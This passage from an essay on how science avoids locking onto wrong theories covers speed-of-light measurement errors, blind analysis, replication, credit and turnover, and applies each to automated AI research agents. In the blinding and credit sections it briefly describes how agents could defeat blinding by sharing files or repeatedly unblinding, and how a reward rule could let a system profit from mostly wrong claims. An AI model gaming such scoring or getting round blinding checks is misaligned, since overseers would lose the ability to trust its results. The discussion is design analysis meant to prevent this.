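There is also a good case that cheap research will widen the range of theories under study. In the earlier calculation, each additional group on the leading theory added less than the one before. Now suppose three theories have probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%, and each group again has a 30% chance of establishing its theory if that theory is right. A community that can afford ten groups should put eight on the first theory, two on the second and none on the third. Once research is cheap enough for it to afford twenty-one groups, it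 should put one on the 1% theory, which it was right to ignore when it could afford only ten.

Such help would have been useful to Kelvin's critics. Perry had only a rough calculation and little support. An agent today could simulate flow in the Earth's interior under many assumptions in an afternoon. Agents also have no careers to damage by working on an unpopular idea.

The benefit depends on what makes the research expensive. Agents can make calculation and reading very cheap, but they do not create more telescope time or more patients, so groups testing different theories will still compete for these. People may also spend the savings on the leading theory, and the *Nature* study suggests that scientists with AI tools have tended to work on topics where data are already plentiful. In the example, the twenty-first group is assigned to the 1% theory only because someone has listed it. If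 a fourth theory is true but nobody has thought of it, a community could fund a thousand groups without assigning any to test it.

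## Rules and rewards that keep questions open

Having many groups work on a question doesn't keep it open if each group stops when its answer matches the others'. Physicists measuring the speed of light stopped in this way. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac (2022) traces how measurements by different methods agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second. The table also includes an earlier result from Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*.

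| Year | Physicists | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 ± 4 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

Michelson's 1927 range for the speed of light includes the modern value, and the next three results were less accurate. Averaging those three, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives 299,773.5 ± 4.8 km/s. The true speed differs from that average by almost four times the margin. Each additional result that agreed narrowed the margin and made the wrong value look more certain.

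Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values for physical constants, had endorsed 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. In 1957 he looked back at eight results from six investigators using four methods, and noted that they agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He suspected that investigators find and correct faults in a new apparatus until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stop looking.

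Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100 and the accepted value is 90. An apparatus has three faults, which shift its reading by −25, +15 and −10, so it reads 80. The investigator fixes the first fault and gets 105, then fixes the second and gets 90. This matches the accepted value, so the investigator stops looking and the third fault remains.

Birge had also helped to make the wrong value look precise. He divided the 1935 observations into good and bad and based the ± 6 on the good ones. Using all the observations would have given a margin of about ± 13, and the modern value differs from the wrong one by less than one and a half times that margin.

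### Published errors that were too small

Such mistakes are common in physics. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was wrong by three times its stated uncertainty because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In another of their examples, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from the old average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found the experimental cause. Isaac cites their work for the general pattern that a constant's stated uncertainty shrinks with each revision, while its value often jumps outside the previous range.

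Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked how well scientists judge their errors, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If scientists judged their errors correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, about one pair of measurements in 1.75 million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 2% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 7.8% for physical constants.

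Some of these errors have causes that nobody could reasonably have listed. For five years, physicists at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, measured the mass of the Z boson without accounting for current leaking from the local electric railway. The current flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. The physicists discovered this only after better monitoring showed the field varying unexpectedly.

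### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

Blind analysis prevents the kind of stopping that Birge described by hiding the final result from the analysts until they have settled how to calculate it. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as adding an unknown number to the result, setting aside the most sensitive data, or developing the method on synthetic data. In the example with three faults, the investigator would see 90 plus a secret number and could not tell that the true result matched the accepted value. The only sensible rule would be to stop after finishing a list of checks.

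Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, went further when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with its own additional secret shift. The team removed these shifts when every group had finished, and corrected the clock only after comparing the results and deciding to publish. This blinding did not cover the theoretical prediction, which differed from the 2021 measurement by 4.2 sigma. Many physicists took the discrepancy as a hint of unknown particles, but it disappeared in 2025 when theorists adopted a new prediction, based on a different way of calculating its most difficult part.

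It is hard to say how much blinding has reduced bias, because nobody knows what the same teams would have reported without it. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call the evidence of past bias "at least circumstantial". Blinding is uncommon in the life sciences, where Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) found, in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, that studies without it tend to report larger effects and more significant results. Some of that difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to use blinding.

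Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blind analysis requires at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to plan the analysis. Software can easily meet this condition. Saul Perlmutter, who led one of the supernova teams, and Robert MacCoun have proposed blind analysis for the social sciences. In a passage that Christensen quotes, they note that a computer program usually does the hiding. An automated research system could keep the secret number in a file that its agents don't have permission to open, and reveal the result only after they submit their final code.

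This protection works even though the accepted value, such as the speed of light, appears in a language model's training text, because the agent has no access to the size of the shift applied to its own figure. Hiding gene names had a similar benefit in Zhang and Li's study.

Blinding could fail in two ways. The data aren't really hidden if the same agent both hides and analyses them, or if the agent's parts share files. And a system that can reveal the result, change its method and start again has the same freedom as Birge's investigator. Since an agent can repeat an analysis in minutes, while a human team can rarely repeat a ten-year experiment, the software should record every unblinding and allow only one for each dataset.

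Blinding keeps researchers from adjusting a calculation until it gives the answer they expect. It would not have helped Kelvin, who made no such adjustment to his estimate of the Earth's age but did not consider that rock flows.

### Repeating the work with different equipment

People who needed accurate distances helped expose the error in the accepted speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers guided aircraft with Oboe, a radar system that calculated distance from the time a signal took to return. They noticed systematic errors, which mostly vanished when they replaced the official value with 299,787.6 kilometres per second. Over 400 kilometres, Birge's value would misplace a point by about 22 metres.

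After the war, Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between distances measured by an American radar system and those from ground surveys. He rechecked the instruments and calculations and, as a last resort, used the known distances to calculate the speed of light, getting 299,792.4 kilometres per second. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same kind of discrepancy, and her correction implied a speed of 299,792.3.

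The earlier measurements had also used different instruments. If Birge was right, replication failed to expose the error because every investigator knew what answer to expect. Aslakson knew the accepted value too, but he was trying to match distances on the ground, and agreeing with other physicists would not have made his maps accurate.

Bailey's data include a rough test of this explanation. In some studies, many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In these studies, 12% of pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. The laboratories were of mixed quality and worked in other fields, which must account for some of the gap. The figure for comparisons between national standards laboratories was 6.2%, still well above that for particle physics.

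Even good replication leaves some doubt. Bailey notes that nobody can change all the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers at once, so an error may survive in whatever stays the same.

Automated systems can repeat an analysis at almost no cost and vary its conditions far more often than people would. But copies of one base model tend to have the same blind spots, so a rerun by a copy mainly checks for accidents and coding mistakes. A stronger replication would use another base model, newly written code and, for laboratory work, a different type of instrument. The second system should receive the question and the samples, but not the first system's answer. It also needs adequate records of what the first one did, which most submissions in Lee and colleagues' study lacked.

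### Credit for being first

Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the runner-up was. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this priority rule benefits society by drawing researchers to work where they are likely to add something. Society gains little from a repeated discovery, and the rule gives little credit for one.

The priority rule can spread research groups across competing theories, as the earlier example of ten groups and two theories shows. Each group has a 30% chance of establishing its theory if that theory is right, and the theories have a 51% and a 49% chance of being right. If every success earned full credit, a group would have a 15.3% chance of credit on the likelier theory and 14.7% on the other, however many rivals it had, so all ten would choose the likelier one. Under the priority rule, only the first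 group to succeed gets credit, so if all ten worked on the same theory, some would have a better chance of credit by switching to the other.

The rule is too weak when one theory is far ahead. If the two theories are 90% and 10% likely, each of ten groups on the leading theory has an 8.7% chance of being first, while a group that switched would have only a 3% chance. So no group switches, although the community would do best with two groups on the unlikely theory. If establishing that theory earned four times as much credit, exactly two groups would find it worthwhile to switch. Human science gives extra credit for surprising results. For example, Perlmutter, Schmidt and Riess shared a Nobel Prize in 2011 for their unexpected supernova results.

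Credit has drawbacks as a safeguard. The priority rule gives almost no credit for replication, since a team that confirms a result is by definition not the first to report it. Recognition can also arrive too late to encourage anyone, as when geophysicists published a defence of Perry's neglected argument more than a century after he made it.

Software doesn't seek a reputation unless someone trains it to, so a training or scoring rule has to do the work of credit. Designers could apply the fourfold bonus directly, or simply assign two groups to the unlikely theory. A bonus needs a matching penalty, though. Suppose a claim to have overturned a theory earns $B$ if it is right and costs $C$ if it is wrong. Making the claim then pays whenever its probability of being right is above

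$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $B = 4$ and $C = 1$ the threshold is 20%, so a system could gain from claims that are wrong almost four times out of five. Raising the penalty to 4 moves the threshold to 50%, but also discourages the system from reporting unlikely claims that deserve a test. It would be better to reward proposing and testing a rival theory separately from claiming that it is true.

Someone also has to find out which claims were right. The designers of an invented world already know, so they can reward an agent for admitting that its theory is unfinished. In a real field the answer may take decades, which is too long for a training run. Rewarding a new theory for predicting the next results better than the old one avoids that wait, but it can favour a wrong theory. It would have favoured Asaph Hall's adjusted law of gravity, at least until someone tested the law against the Moon's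 motion and found that it failed.

### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Earlier studies found little support for one version of this idea, that established scientists are slower than beginners to accept major new theories. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined ordinary research in the life sciences, where no major new theory was displacing an old one.

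The researchers identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software to group papers by subject and found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, measuring how the two sets diverged after each death.

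Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, a change small enough to be chance. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most influential work:

| Later citations, compared with all papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
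|---|---|
| Bottom half | almost none |
| Between the top 25% and the top 5% | +13% |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by 14%, while papers that cited such work did not increase. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics but brought ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and his co-authors found no sign that the newcomers radically disrupted the subfield. The study is therefore evidence that turnover brings in fresh approaches, but it provides less evidence about whether turnover overturns theories. They also warn against applying the results to fields that are organized differently, such as particle physics.

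Turnover therefore depends on outsiders who are ready to enter. A company can replace a language model within months, and the new model may be more capable. But it may not be much of an outsider, because it usually learns from much of the same text as the old model, and its training text may also include papers the old model wrote.

Suppose that 5 of 100 papers on some question support a rival theory. Agents running on one model then write 900 more, all in favour of the leading theory. Only 0.5% of the papers available to the next model now support the rival, down from 5%, even if the 900 contain no new evidence. The bias toward the leading theory is stronger if developers train the next model directly on the old model's answers, or give it the old system's list of rejected hypotheses.

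Developers could label machine-written papers and keep them out of the training data for at least one model. They could also have a new model analyse the raw data before it reads its predecessor's conclusions. The drawback is that both steps withhold earlier work that may be mostly right.

### Whether science has become more conservative

Stanford later claimed that modern institutions have made scientists even more likely to miss serious alternatives, because scientists now have less freedom to develop unorthodox theories. Many earlier scientists, such as Darwin, had private means and could spend decades on an idea their colleagues disliked. Science then became a profession, and newcomers now need established researchers' approval to get a job. Since the Second World War, many researchers have depended on grants for specific projects, and reviewers tend to prefer work that looks likely to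 succeed. Large projects also commit hundreds of people to one machine and one plan.

One reply to Stanford's worry is that scientific communities are now larger and better equipped. A hundred times as many scientists, each ten times less likely to propose a radical theory, would still propose ten times as many radical theories. This is a fair point about quantity, but it assumes that the proposals differ. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that the chance that scientists have overlooked a rival theory depends on how their community is organized and how long it has accepted its current theory. On this view, Stanford's worry gives us more reason to distrust some fields than others, which seems right.

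The historical evidence also only partly supports him. Physicists ignored Perry in 1895, long before grant panels and giant laboratories. A century later, large teams of professional astronomers with expensive telescopes persuaded their colleagues that the universe's expansion is accelerating. But the cosmological constant had been available since Einstein, so in that case modern scientists were adopting an unorthodox theory, which is easier than inventing one.

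The study by Azoulay and colleagues gives some evidence of how the conservatism might work. Of the 452 scientists, only three had recently served on the panels that award US government health grants and another three had been journal editors, so few could have kept outsiders away directly. The prospect of challenging a famous researcher seems to have been enough to deter them. Among the most cited scientists, however, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% after the scientist's death if few or none of the scientist's collaborators had served on grant panels, and did not rise if more had. The second group is small and the comparison shows only a correlation, but the pattern fits Stanford's account of peer review.

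Automated systems can avoid some of these pressures. An agent doesn't need a panel's approval to run a simulation that takes little compute, and its designers can reserve part of the budget for projects that reviewers reject. But if a single language model reviews every proposal, its preferences affect the whole programme in a way no human panel's could.

The table sets out what each safeguard needs and whether automated systems can supply it.

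| Safeguard | What it depends on | Whether this holds for automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | Analysts cannot see the result before they fix the method | Yes, if separate software hides the result and reveals it only once |
| Replication | Different instruments and assumptions, and no pressure to match the expected answer | Partly: repeating work is cheap, but the same base model may repeat the error |
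| Credit for overturning theories | Researchers want recognition, and others can eventually tell who was right | Not by itself: a training or scoring rule has to replace credit, often before anyone knows the answer |
| Turnover | Newcomers bring ideas from outside the leader's circle | Partly: replacement is fast, but successors may learn from their predecessors' output |
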